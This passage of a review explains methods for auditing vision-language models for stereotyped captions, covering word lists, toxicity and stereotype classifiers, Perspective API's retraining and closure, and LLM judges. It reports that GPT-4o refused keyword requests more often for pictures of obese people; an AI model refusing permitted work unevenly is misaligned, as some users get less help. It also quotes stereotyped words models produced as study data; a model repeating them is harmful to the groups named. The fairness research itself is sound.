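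MaxToxicity also does not depend on which person received which score. Howard and colleagues therefore checked who had the highest score in the most extreme tenth of results. Pictures of Black people had the highest score in 40–50% of these cases in all five open models, although they make up only 17% of the race-and-gender pictures. Pictures of obese people had it in 60–80%, although they make up 20% of their sets. Chance cannot explain gaps of this size, so they are much better evidence of a group difference than MaxToxicity. They do not establish that the text was stereotyped, since a word such as "fat" may raise a toxicity score on its own.

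Howard and colleagues also tested the language models underlying the five open models, replacing each picture with a sentence that named the person's group and occupation. MaxToxicity in the two tests was correlated, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.77, which suggests that part of the problem came from the language models rather than the pictures.

### Finding the words that go with a group

Howard and colleagues looked for stereotypes with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word appears in one group's text than in all the text together. They calculated it for one group and for all the other groups combined, then subtracted the second value from the first. The result simplifies to:

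score = log₂[(a / A) / (b / B)]

Here a is the number of times the word appears in the group's text, and A is the total number of words in that text. The values b and B are the same counts for all the other groups. Suppose "studious" appears 40 times in 100,000 words about one group and 110 times in 1,100,000 words about the others. The rates are 4 and 1 per 10,000 words, so the score is log₂(4), or 2. The study kept words with a score of at least 1, meaning they were at least twice as common in the group's text. It dropped words with fewer than ten uses.

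Unlike the z-score in *Marked Personas*, this score doesn't account for chance, except by requiring that a word be used at least ten times. In the race-and-gender sets, each open model wrote about 119,000 responses per group to the five main prompts, so a word could make the list by appearing in fewer than one response in 10,000. The lists therefore show what a model sometimes writes but not how often, and Howard and colleagues say most responses were neutral. The lists also combine all five prompts, so a word may come from an invented backstory rather than a caption.

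Many of the distinctive words were harmless, so the researchers had a language model pick out those that "might be considered stereotypical or offensive". The model is named as GPT-4o in the main text but GPT-4-turbo in the appendix. They compared its choices with the majority view of three annotators on 300 words. Precision was 0.82 and recall was 0.29, so for every 100 words the annotators marked, the filter would find 29 and add about six they had not marked. Howard and colleagues conclude that the lists probably understate the problem.

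The lists mix descriptions of appearance with judgments about character. This is because both the annotators and the filter judged words without seeing the pictures, and a single label covered stereotypical and offensive words. The 82% precision therefore does not mean that 82% of the listed words are stereotypes. The table separates some of the descriptions from the judgments.

| Group | Appearance or ancestry | Character, role or behaviour |
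|---|---|---|
| Black men | dreadlocks, afro, african-american | jail, marijuana, rapper |
| Black women | braids, cornrows, curly | bossy, sassy, maid |
| Obese Latino people | overweight, heavyset | lazy, unprofessional, arrogant |
| Old men | white-haired, balding | grumpy, stingy, forgetful |
| Young Asian people | slim, jet-black | studious, quiet, prodigy |
| Middle Eastern men | bearded, turban | terrorism, warlord, suspicious |

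"Dreadlocks", like "hijab" in *VisBias*, may simply be accurate, but "lazy" is unjustified because a single picture cannot establish it. An auditor who counted every word on the lists as a stereotype would exaggerate the problem. Fraser and Kiritchenko also question whether people want text so uniform that nobody could tell which of the four PAIRS pictures it describes.

GPT-4o's lists contained fewer offensive words, but they still linked tattooed Black people with "gangs" and "criminal". The comparison with the open models is uneven because GPT-4o described far fewer pictures, so rare words were less likely to appear. The filter came from the company that makes GPT-4o, so it may miss the stereotypes that GPT-4o tends to write.

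### Competence words and job ratings

The stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, describes stereotypes by two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is whether people seem to intend help or harm, and competence is whether they seem able to carry out that intention. Because the pictures show people at work, Howard and colleagues counted words for competence, using a published dictionary and the answers to the Characteristics prompt.

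Across the models, answers about pictures of obese and old people contained the fewest competence words after adjusting for answer length. The result is fairly clear for obese people. In pictures of computer programmers, for example, InstructBLIP's answers contained an average of 3 competence words for obese men and 23 for skinny men.

The result for age depends on whether the word counts are adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, InstructBLIP used 25 competence words for old female programmers, more than the 14 for skinny women and nearly as many as the 30 for young women. Length can also differ between groups. LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote backstories about three times as long for white women as for Indian women. An auditor should therefore report both the raw count and the rate per word.

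The researchers also asked the open models to rate each person's job performance from 1 to 10. No picture can show how well someone does a job, so there is no correct rating, but the average should be the same for every group.

| Model | Obese men | Skinny men | Old men | Young men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 3.37 | 8.81 | 6.94 | 8.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.00 | 8.60 | 8.14 | 8.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 7.10 | 8.30 | 8.09 | 8.25 |
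| InstructBLIP | 8.56 | 8.82 | 8.71 | 8.77 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 7.92 | 7.99 | 7.94 | 7.99 |

Every model rated obese men lower than skinny men, by 0.07 to 5.44 points. The gaps between old and young men were smaller. Salaries followed a different pattern. BakLLaVA offered old men about $50,000 and young men about $39,000, and it offered obese men slightly more than skinny men. It also, unexpectedly, gave Black men a higher performance rating (9.37) than white men (8.34). A single question about ratings can therefore mislead readers about how a model treats a group.

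### Refusals and real photographs

When asked for keywords for a person's characteristics, GPT-4o refused for 5.9% of the pictures of obese women and 4.0% of those of obese men, compared with 0.6% to 1.5% for the other physical groups. A refusal contains no insult, so these refusals may have lowered GPT-4o's MaxToxicity. They are also a disparity, because users would get less help with pictures of obese people. An auditor who discards refusals before comparing groups would miss this disparity.

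Howard and colleagues also tested the open models on PATA, a collection of 4,934 real photographs, to check that the results did not depend on generated pictures. PATA has no matched sets, so they compared the 90th percentile of toxicity scores across groups. With the Characteristics prompt, BakLLaVA's 90th-percentile score was 0.25 for Black men and 0.22 for Black women, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for the other groups. LLaVA-1.5 7B showed a similar gap.

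The paper says that all the models produced the most toxic text for Black people, but in its own figures LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 0.11 for Black men and women, the same as for Asian men and women and Indian women. The scenes in the photographs may also differ between groups, which was the original problem. Still, where both tests found a gap, neither the use of generated people nor differences between scenes is likely to explain both results.

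### Can the group change while everything else stays the same?

The pictures of people in these experiments came from an image generator, prompted with words such as "Black woman", and the generator may introduce stereotypes. If it puts a kimono on an Asian woman, a caption that mentions the kimono is accurate, and the stereotype came from the generator. "Kimono" appears in all five open models' lists for Asian women, and "sombrero" in two of the lists for Latino men, but the captions alone cannot show how many of those garments were in the pictures.

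Both studies also rely on perceived groups, limited to two genders and a few racial categories. Howard and colleagues say that nobody can reliably identify a person's race or gender from appearance. The results therefore describe how models respond to visible cues that many viewers associate with a group, and may not apply to members who lack them.

Critics, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, object more fundamentally to the idea of a counterfactual. They argue that an experimenter can't switch a person's race and leave the rest of that person's life unchanged, because race is not a separate part of a person. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they are changing a picture rather than a person, and that a picture's background can stay the same.

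That reply is convincing for the background but less so for the person, because someone still has to decide whether hair, clothes and a headscarf belong to the group or to the scene. If the headscarf changes with the group, some differences between captions will be accurate descriptions of clothing. If it stays fixed, the experiment excludes a cue that might trigger a stereotype. Either choice can be reasonable, but they test different things, so auditors should state which one they chose.

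### Does image colour affect the result?

Matching pictures can also differ in ways that people hardly notice. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge this risk for PAIRS, and *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests one such difference, colour. Its collection, BASIC, has 18,360 generated pictures of people in 102 occupations. Each scene appears with two genders, six racial groups and three colour versions (white, red and blue). Eight models received the prompt "Describe this person objectively", which is close to an ordinary request for a caption.

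Choi and colleagues scored each description for warmth and competence. They used a model that represents text as a list of numbers, and averaged the representations of words such as "friendly" and "sincere" to get a direction for warmth. Words such as "capable" and "intelligent" gave a direction for competence. Because the two directions overlap, the warmth score subtracts the part that competence accounts for:

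warmth = (w − d × c) / (1 − d²)

Here w and c are the description's similarity to the warmth and competence directions, and d is the similarity between those directions. If w is 0.30, c is 0.25 and d is 0.6, the warmth score is (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.64, or about 0.23. The competence score uses the same formula with w and c swapped.

Colour alone changed the scores. All eight models' descriptions scored lower on competence for blue pictures than for red ones, and seven models' descriptions also scored lower for blue pictures than for white ones. In every model, descriptions of red pictures scored lower on warmth than descriptions of blue or white ones.

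The published test statistics do not give the size of these effects, but dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives an estimate. If Choi and colleagues used every possible pair, the competence gap between blue and white pictures was about 0.14 standard deviations for both Qwen2.5-7B and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Gender made a difference of only 0.01 for Qwen but 0.38 for Llama. Colour therefore has a small influence, but in some models it can matter more than the person's gender.

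The meaning of the scores is less clear. In seven models, women scored higher on competence than men, and in six, men scored higher on warmth, which is the reverse of the familiar stereotype. Yet the distinctive words included "intellectual" and "distinguished" for men and "graceful" and "elegant" for women, so the scores may measure something other than warmth and competence. The editing also targeted the colour of people's clothes, and a white coat can be a real clue to someone's job. The experiment gives good evidence that colour changes the text, but weaker evidence that it changes the stereotypes.

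In other counterfactual sets, random differences in colour would add noise and raise MaxToxicity, but would largely cancel out in word counts over thousands of sets. If the generator consistently gave one group warmer or darker pictures, however, an effect of colour could look like an effect of race or gender in the word lists. Auditors can easily check for this by comparing the average colour and brightness of each group's pictures before they collect any captions.

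## Scoring text with trained classifiers

Howard and colleagues' MaxToxicity uses a trained classifier, which can flag phrasing that no word list contains and can score a single caption without comparing groups. But the classifier's scores reflect what its labellers were looking for, and most such classifiers were trained on online comments or made-up sentences, not captions.

### What each score measures

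A toxicity score estimates how rude or hostile a text is. The best-known scoring service is Perspective, launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It scores six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and reports that researchers usually use only the toxicity score. It also reports that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the service's documentation. That is roughly 80 words, so much of a long caption may go unscored.

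A sentiment score measures whether the tone of a text is positive or negative. VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014, is a common choice. It isn't a trained classifier but a lexicon with rules. People rated thousands of words from −4 to +4, and the rules adjust these ratings for negation, emphasis and punctuation. VADER then adds up the ratings and squeezes the total, x, into a range from −1 to +1:

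compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

"Good" has a rating of 1.9, which gives a compound score of 0.44. "Very" adds 0.293 to the rating, so "very good" scores 0.49. "Not" multiplies the rating of "good" by −0.74, so "not good" scores −0.34.

Regard measures how respectfully a text portrays a group. Sheng and colleagues introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) because a sentence can have a cheerful tone and still give someone a low social standing. They had people label the portrayal of a group as negative, neutral or positive, and trained a classifier on those labels.

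A stereotype classifier is meant to detect directly what the auditor wants to know, whether a text expresses a stereotype. The table shows what an auditor could expect from each kind of score on four invented captions.

| Caption | Toxicity | Sentiment | Regard | Stereotype classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An Asian boy who is good at maths does his homework" | Low | Positive | Positive | Should flag it |
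| "A smiling Latina woman is happy to clean other people's houses" | Low | Positive | Neutral or negative | Should flag it |
| "A gay man waters his plants" | Possibly high | Neutral | Neutral | Should not flag it |
| "A terrible storm has destroyed a Nigerian woman's house" | Low | Negative | Neutral | Should not flag it |

The caption about maths repeats a belief that *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) gives as a standard example of a stereotype. The caption contains no insult, and VADER would score it 0.44 because of the word "good". Regard may detect the stereotype in the caption about the cleaner, but it would also miss the one about maths, because being good at maths is a compliment.

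Toxicity scores miss polite stereotypes, and according to the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, Perspective also misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognise. None of the four scores is based on the picture, so they can't be used to tell whether the photograph supports a flagged caption.

### Identity words and dialect

Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless text. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. The classifier had probably learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity because they appeared in many of the abusive comments in its training data. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to address it, but later studies found that Perspective still flagged LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs too often.

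An auditor can test for this error by changing only the identity word in a caption. If "A gay man waters his plants" scores much higher than "A tall man waters his plants", the identity word is raising the score. Howard and colleagues found that pictures of Black people most often produced the highest toxicity score. Some of that gap could arise because captions of Black people mention race more often than captions of white people do.

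Toxicity classifiers also make errors with African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labels in the training data were part of the cause. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English.

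Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flags African American English disproportionately. Outsiders can measure this disparity but cannot explain it, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the comments. The cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Perspective's scores also vary by language. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

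These errors can also affect the models an auditor tests. Of the 241 papers, 29 used Perspective to filter training data. Filtering out text with high scores removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ content, so a model trained on the rest may perform worse on text by or about those communities. If an auditor then scores the model's output with Perspective, the scores won't reflect this loss.

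Most captions are in standard English, so dialect is less of a problem than identity words. Dialect matters when a model copies speech from a picture or writes in the voice of the person shown, as Howard and colleagues' "Pretend" prompt required. If a model imitated African American English only for pictures of Black people, its toxicity scores might rise even if nothing it wrote was hostile. The imitation could itself be a stereotype, but the toxicity score would not show that.

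### How a stereotype classifier learns

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, then fine-tune it on sentences that people have labelled. For each sentence, the model produces a probability for every label, and training adjusts the model to make the correct label more likely. Developers use a separate set of sentences to choose settings, and a third set, which the model has not seen, to measure accuracy.

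The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the sentences under one label from those under another. If every stereotype in the training data were short and every neutral sentence were long, the classifier could score well by measuring length. The quality of the training data therefore matters more than the choice of model.

Much of the data used to train stereotype classifiers comes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, although researchers created both to test whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences. Both consist largely of matched sentences. In StereoSet, for example, one sentence stereotypes a group and another is less stereotypical of the same group. Workers hired online wrote the examples. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that other workers checked samples from both datasets and judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet examples valid.

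Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined both collections in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* and found more basic faults. Some examples contain no recognisable stereotype. Some compare groups that are not natural counterparts, or change several things at once, so a model may prefer one sentence for reasons unrelated to the group. Others mix two stereotypes or contain spelling or grammar errors.

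*StereoDetect* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives examples of such faults in StereoSet, including several new ones. One entry describes a painter from Spain as "moody and very creative" and is labeled a stereotype of Spaniards, though the description fits painters better. Another calls Afghanistan war-torn, which is a claim about the country rather than its people. A third begins "Brahmin is a country in the middle east", probably because the writer confused Brahmins, an Indian social class, with Bahrain. A classifier trained on these labels would also learn their mistakes.

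### StereoDetect's five labels

Shejole and Bhattacharyya created a new dataset, also called StereoDetect, to fix these problems. They argue that earlier work confused stereotypes with biased remarks about one person. Their dataset has 9,112 sentences with five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | A common generalisation about a group | "Software developers are nerdy." |
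| Anti-stereotype | A generalisation that contradicts the common one | "Historians are athletic." |
| Bias | An opinionated statement about an individual or an unnamed group | "The psychologist sits in a big chair and he does not show any emotion." |
| Neutral, names a group | A factual claim, true or false | "Crimean Tatars are a Central African ethnic group" |
| Neutral, names no group | An ordinary statement | "My dog is small." |

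Shejole and Bhattacharyya define a stereotype by five elements: the group, the attribute, the relation between them, the society that holds the belief and the period. Under this definition, a sentence's wording is not enough to identify a stereotype, because someone also has to know what the society believes. In the United States, for example, people stereotyped Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first. The labels in StereoDetect reflect American stereotypes from 2020–21.

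Most of the stereotypes and anti-stereotypes come from StereoSet. The researchers removed faulty entries and rewrote the rest as generalisations. For example, an entry that introduced Hispanic people and continued "They love to dance" became "Hispanics love to dance". Stereotypes of LGBTQ+ people came from another dataset, WinoQueer, and GPT-4o wrote the opposites of these stereotypes. For neutral sentences about groups, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write false versions of them. Three annotators checked the new material, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.87 for the opposites and 0.91 for the neutral sentences.

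The distinction between stereotype and bias matters for captions because they nearly always describe particular people. "A poor but cheerful Mexican man sells fruit" makes no claim about Mexicans in general, so StereoDetect's definitions would class it as bias, not a stereotype. An auditor who counted only the "stereotype" label could therefore miss almost all the stereotyped attributes in a set of captions. Counting both labels would avoid this, but the "bias" label also covers opinions that have nothing to do with a group. The dataset also does not always follow these definitions. It labels "The Japanese worker was quite smart" a stereotype, although the sentence describes a single worker.

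Bias and stereotypes are still closely related. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) found that training a model to detect both made it better at detecting bias. Experiments with sentiment analysis indicated that the improvement came from the connection between bias and stereotypes, not simply from learning two tasks at once.

### Accuracy on StereoDetect

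Shejole and Bhattacharyya report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the opening section, with 60% precision and 75% recall, would have an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all labels. The table compares two fine-tuned models with GPT-4o, which received definitions of the labels but no examples.

| Label | BERT, fine-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o |
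|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Anti-stereotype | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Bias | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Neutral, names a group | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Neutral, names no group | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Gemma's macro-F1 of 0.95 is high partly because the average includes categories that are easy to recognise by style. BERT identified neutral sentences about groups almost perfectly but did poorly on stereotypes. Those neutral sentences came from Wikipedia or imitated it, so a model could recognise them by their encyclopaedic style. Bias sentences often describe one person ("The psychologist sits"), while stereotypes usually have a plural subject ("Psychologists are"), which gives the model another clue. GPT-4o could not learn these cues from examples, which may partly explain its F1 of 0.21 for bias.

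The fine-tuned Gemma model had an F1 of 1.00 on sentences about sexual orientation, compared with 0.86 for gender stereotypes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya suggest that this is because the LGBTQ+ stereotypes are negative and the anti-stereotypes are positive. If so, a sentiment score might have separated them nearly as well. A classifier that relied on this difference would fail on a favourable stereotype of gay men.

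### Tests on other data

A classifier's accuracy on sentences like its training data does not reliably predict its accuracy on other text. Shejole and Bhattacharyya therefore compared their Gemma model with classifiers trained on MGSD and EMGSD, two earlier datasets that draw on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The labels differ, so they had to merge some categories.

| Test data | What the score covers | MGSD classifier | EMGSD classifier | StereoDetect classifier |
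|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoDetect | Stereotypes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| MGSD | Bias and neutral, weighted average | 0.99 | not tested | 0.75 |
| EMGSD | Stereotypes and bias together | not tested | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The evidence is mixed for Shejole and Bhattacharyya's conclusion that their StereoDetect classifier generalises better. The older classifiers did badly on StereoDetect, but the StereoDetect classifier did much worse than the MGSD classifier on MGSD. EMGSD is the only other dataset on which the StereoDetect classifier did better, by about one point. That comparison excluded EMGSD's "neutral" sentences because many are really anti-stereotypes, so it is weaker evidence about false alarms.

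MGSD's "unrelated" sentences help to explain both results, because many of them are nonsense, such as "He is a magazine." A classifier trained on them may learn to separate nonsense from sense and then treat any sensible sentence as a possible stereotype. The MGSD classifier labelled "Humans eat food" and "Hello, my dog is cute" as gender stereotypes. Both older classifiers also flagged "Not all Muslims are violent", which rejects a stereotype.

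The StereoDetect classifier gave the expected label for six of the seven sentences in this comparison, including "Asians are good at math". It placed the other, "Man went to the mosque", under "other" instead of "neutral", and that sentence most resembles a caption. The researchers chose the sentences, so the total is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy. Before using any of these classifiers, an auditor should label a few hundred captions by hand and measure precision and recall on them.

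### When most flags are wrong

Because precision falls when stereotypes are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of captions contain a stereotype, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of harmless captions. Among 10,000 captions:

- 100 contain stereotypes, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 495 of them.

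Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of captions that contain a stereotype. The same classifier gives very different results as it changes.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 captions | False alarms per 10,000 captions | Precision |
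|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Stereotypes make up 376 of the 1,850 sentences in StereoDetect's test set, or 20%. If the best classifier's precision and recall are both about 90%, it flags about 2.6% of the sentences that aren't stereotypes. If only 1% of sentences were stereotypes, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 26%. Real captions would also have a different mix of harmless sentences, which could raise or lower the false-positive rate.

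Perspective's scores can be misread in a similar way. Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in that collection were toxic. In a collection where only 1% of texts are toxic, about 8% of the texts with that score would be toxic. The scores also do not measure severity, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a text is very toxic.

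As with the crime words, false alarms can hide part of a disparity. If 2% of one group's captions and 1% of another's contain stereotypes, the classifier above would flag 6.7% and about 5.9% of them, respectively. The flagged rate would be only about 15% higher for the first group, although its true rate is twice as high.

The opposite error arises if the classifier reacts to identity words. If 1% of captions contain stereotypes in both groups, but the false-positive rate is 8% for one group and 5% for the other, the classifier flags 8.8% and 5.9%. It would seem to show a disparity of 50% where none exists. An auditor can correct for both problems by checking a sample of captions from each group by hand and estimating the classifier's error rates separately:

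estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the group with 6.7% flagged, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), the true value of 2%. When stereotypes are rare, the hand-checked sample has to be large. If the estimated false-positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the result would fall from 2% to 0.8%.

### Retraining and the closure of Perspective

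Classifiers that run on a company's servers can change without warning. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of such changes by rescoring old texts with Perspective. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test language models. The published scores, from 2020 or earlier, put 21,744 of the openings above the threshold for toxicity. When they rescored the same collection in February 2023, only 11,676 openings exceeded the threshold, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

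Retraining Perspective also altered comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. HELM scored each model when it joined the benchmark, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxicity rates of 13 models changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd.

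Jigsaw had reasons to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change and earlier versions had known biases. But it did not publish version numbers, and it told users that it could not announce every update. Researchers who kept their texts could at least score old and new material together. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's closure makes this impossible, so nobody will be able to check or reproduce results that rely on its scores.

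According to Perspective API's closure notice, demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. After 31 December 2026, auditors will not be able to score a new model's captions the way Howard and colleagues did and compare the results. Their comparisons between groups should be more reliable than the scores themselves, if the same version of Perspective scored all the groups. Even so, a later version with less bias against identity words might have produced smaller gaps.

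Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Developers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score new captions.

The existing replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and according to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label may change. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. They recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose scores developers have checked against real outcomes. An auditor who downloads an open classifier and records its version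 can get the same score for the same caption years later, but a toxicity score still doesn't measure stereotypes.

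## Using language models as judges

An auditor needs new labelled data to change the definition of a stereotype that a trained classifier uses. An LLM judge takes its instructions in ordinary language, so a new definition only requires a new prompt. But small differences in the prompt, or in the text being judged, can change the verdict. The auditor also still needs human labels to measure how often the judge is right.

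### One broad question or six narrow ones

A judge prompt contains a text, a question and usually a list of allowed answers. It may also define its terms and include worked examples. The simplest prompts use one broad question, such as "Does this caption contain a stereotype? Answer yes or no." The model then has to decide what counts as a stereotype, whether the caption concerns a group and whether it states a fact, but its one-word answer shows none of these decisions. Howard and colleagues used a similarly broad question in their word filter, which missed most of the words that annotators had marked.

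Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, describe software that looks for stereotypes in the text used to train language models. The software first uses a word list to select sentences that mention a group. The model Qwen2.5-7B then answers six questions, in order, to determine whether each sentence contains a stereotype.

The table shows the answers for one of the prompt's worked examples, "Young women are usually too emotional to make a decision!" The last column gives plausible answers for the invented caption from the opening section, "A poor but cheerful Mexican man in a sombrero sells fruit at a market."

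| Question | Young women | Market seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the sentence contain a label for a social group? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. What is the full label? | "young women" | "a Mexican man" |
| 3. Does the sentence reflect beliefs about the group, rather than facts? | Yes | Unclear |
| 4. What information does it give? | "are usually too emotional to make a decision" | Poor but cheerful, wears a sombrero, sells fruit |
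| 5. Is that a probable behaviour, feature or trait of the group? | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Does the sentence contain a stereotype? | Yes | Depends on question 3 |

Because the model writes its verdict last, the five earlier answers can influence it. They also help an auditor see where a wrong verdict may have come from. For captions, the most likely source is question 3, because a caption reads like a factual description and a judge that cannot see the picture may accept "poor" as a fact.

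The worked examples in the prompt can also affect the judge's labels. One of them is a sentence about women in science "fighting harder than their male peers just to do their work", which the prompt marks as a stereotype, though it could also be a factual claim about discrimination. A judge that follows this example might flag a caption that only describes an obstacle someone faces.

On 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, the judge was right 93.4% of the time. A classifier whose training data included StereoSet did equally well. On 134 sentences from news articles, websites and Wikipedia, the judge's accuracy fell to 68.7% and the classifier's to 58.2%.

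The judge's 68.7% accuracy overstates how well it detected stereotypes. Görge and colleagues report precision and recall as averages over stereotyped and harmless sentences, but the separate figures can be calculated. About 30 of the 134 sentences contained stereotypes, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. The judge found 26 of the stereotyped sentences and wrongly flagged 38 harmless ones, giving it a recall of 87% and a precision of 41%.

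Görge and colleagues added a second step to remove false alarms. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, describes the wording of each flagged sentence, such as whether it concerns a whole group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single event. A formula fitted to people's ratings converts these descriptions into a score from 0 to 1, and only sentences that score above a threshold count as stereotypes.

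This raised accuracy to 79.9%. False alarms fell from 38 to 15, but the number of stereotypes found also fell, from 26 to 18. The true accuracy may be a little lower, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences. When they ran the software on a much larger collection, its false alarms included "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which states only the man's religion and origin. A caption that mentions someone's religion could trigger the same error.

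The study did not test the same model with a single broad question, so it does not show how much the six questions helped.

### Comparing answers to different users

OpenAI used a broad question on a much larger scale. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether the name leads to stereotyped answers. They took prompts from a pool of 1.1 million real user messages and had six OpenAI models answer them under names that suggest different genders or races. GPT-4o then judged the answers in pairs. For gender, it chose one of three options:

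- Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- Giving the first answer to a man and the second to a woman would be a harmful stereotype.
- Neither would be.

The judge's prompt did not reveal which answer went with which name. When earlier versions did, the judge called nearly any difference between the answers a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the names. Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders.

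Chatbots give varied answers even to the same user, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. One of their examples is a request for "ECE" projects, which a chatbot may interpret as either education or engineering. Suppose it suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest:

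- Stereotype (woman gets education, man gets engineering): 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs
- Reverse (woman gets engineering, man gets education): 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs
- Net rate: 36% − 16% = 20%

The net rate is the difference between 60% and 40%. If both groups got education projects half the time, each kind of pair would make up 25% and the net rate would be zero. Subtraction also cancels the judge's false alarms if they are equally common in both directions.

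For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. Story writing produced the highest rates, with GPT-3.5 Turbo above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that their bias was roughly 3 to 12 times greater than it was afterward.

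An auditor could use the same design for captions of counterfactual image sets by giving the judge two captions without saying which picture each describes. But captions often contain words such as "man" and "her", which reveal the group. The auditor would have to remove these first, and other clues might remain.

### Agreement by type of bias

To check the judge, Eloundou and colleagues asked crowdworkers nearly the same question about pairs of answers to public prompts. They used 50 pairs for gender and ran similar tests for race. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. All racial comparisons are with White-sounding names.

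| Judge | Gender | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o agreed well with people on gender stereotypes but poorly on stereotypes of Hispanic people, so a judge that works for one kind of stereotype may not work for another. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. That holds for three of the columns, but Llama 3.1 405B did much better than GPT-4o on stereotypes of Hispanic people. With so few pairs, chance may explain part of the gap. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

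The correlations probably also overstate how well the judge would match people on ordinary chats. The researchers chose the pairs to cover the whole range of ratings, including strong stereotypes, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. In ordinary chats, nearly every pair would have a rating close to zero.

GPT-4o could also be far more certain than people. In a separate test, it compared two corrections of a grammar mistake and gave a 100% probability that the first used simpler language, while the human raters slightly favoured the second.

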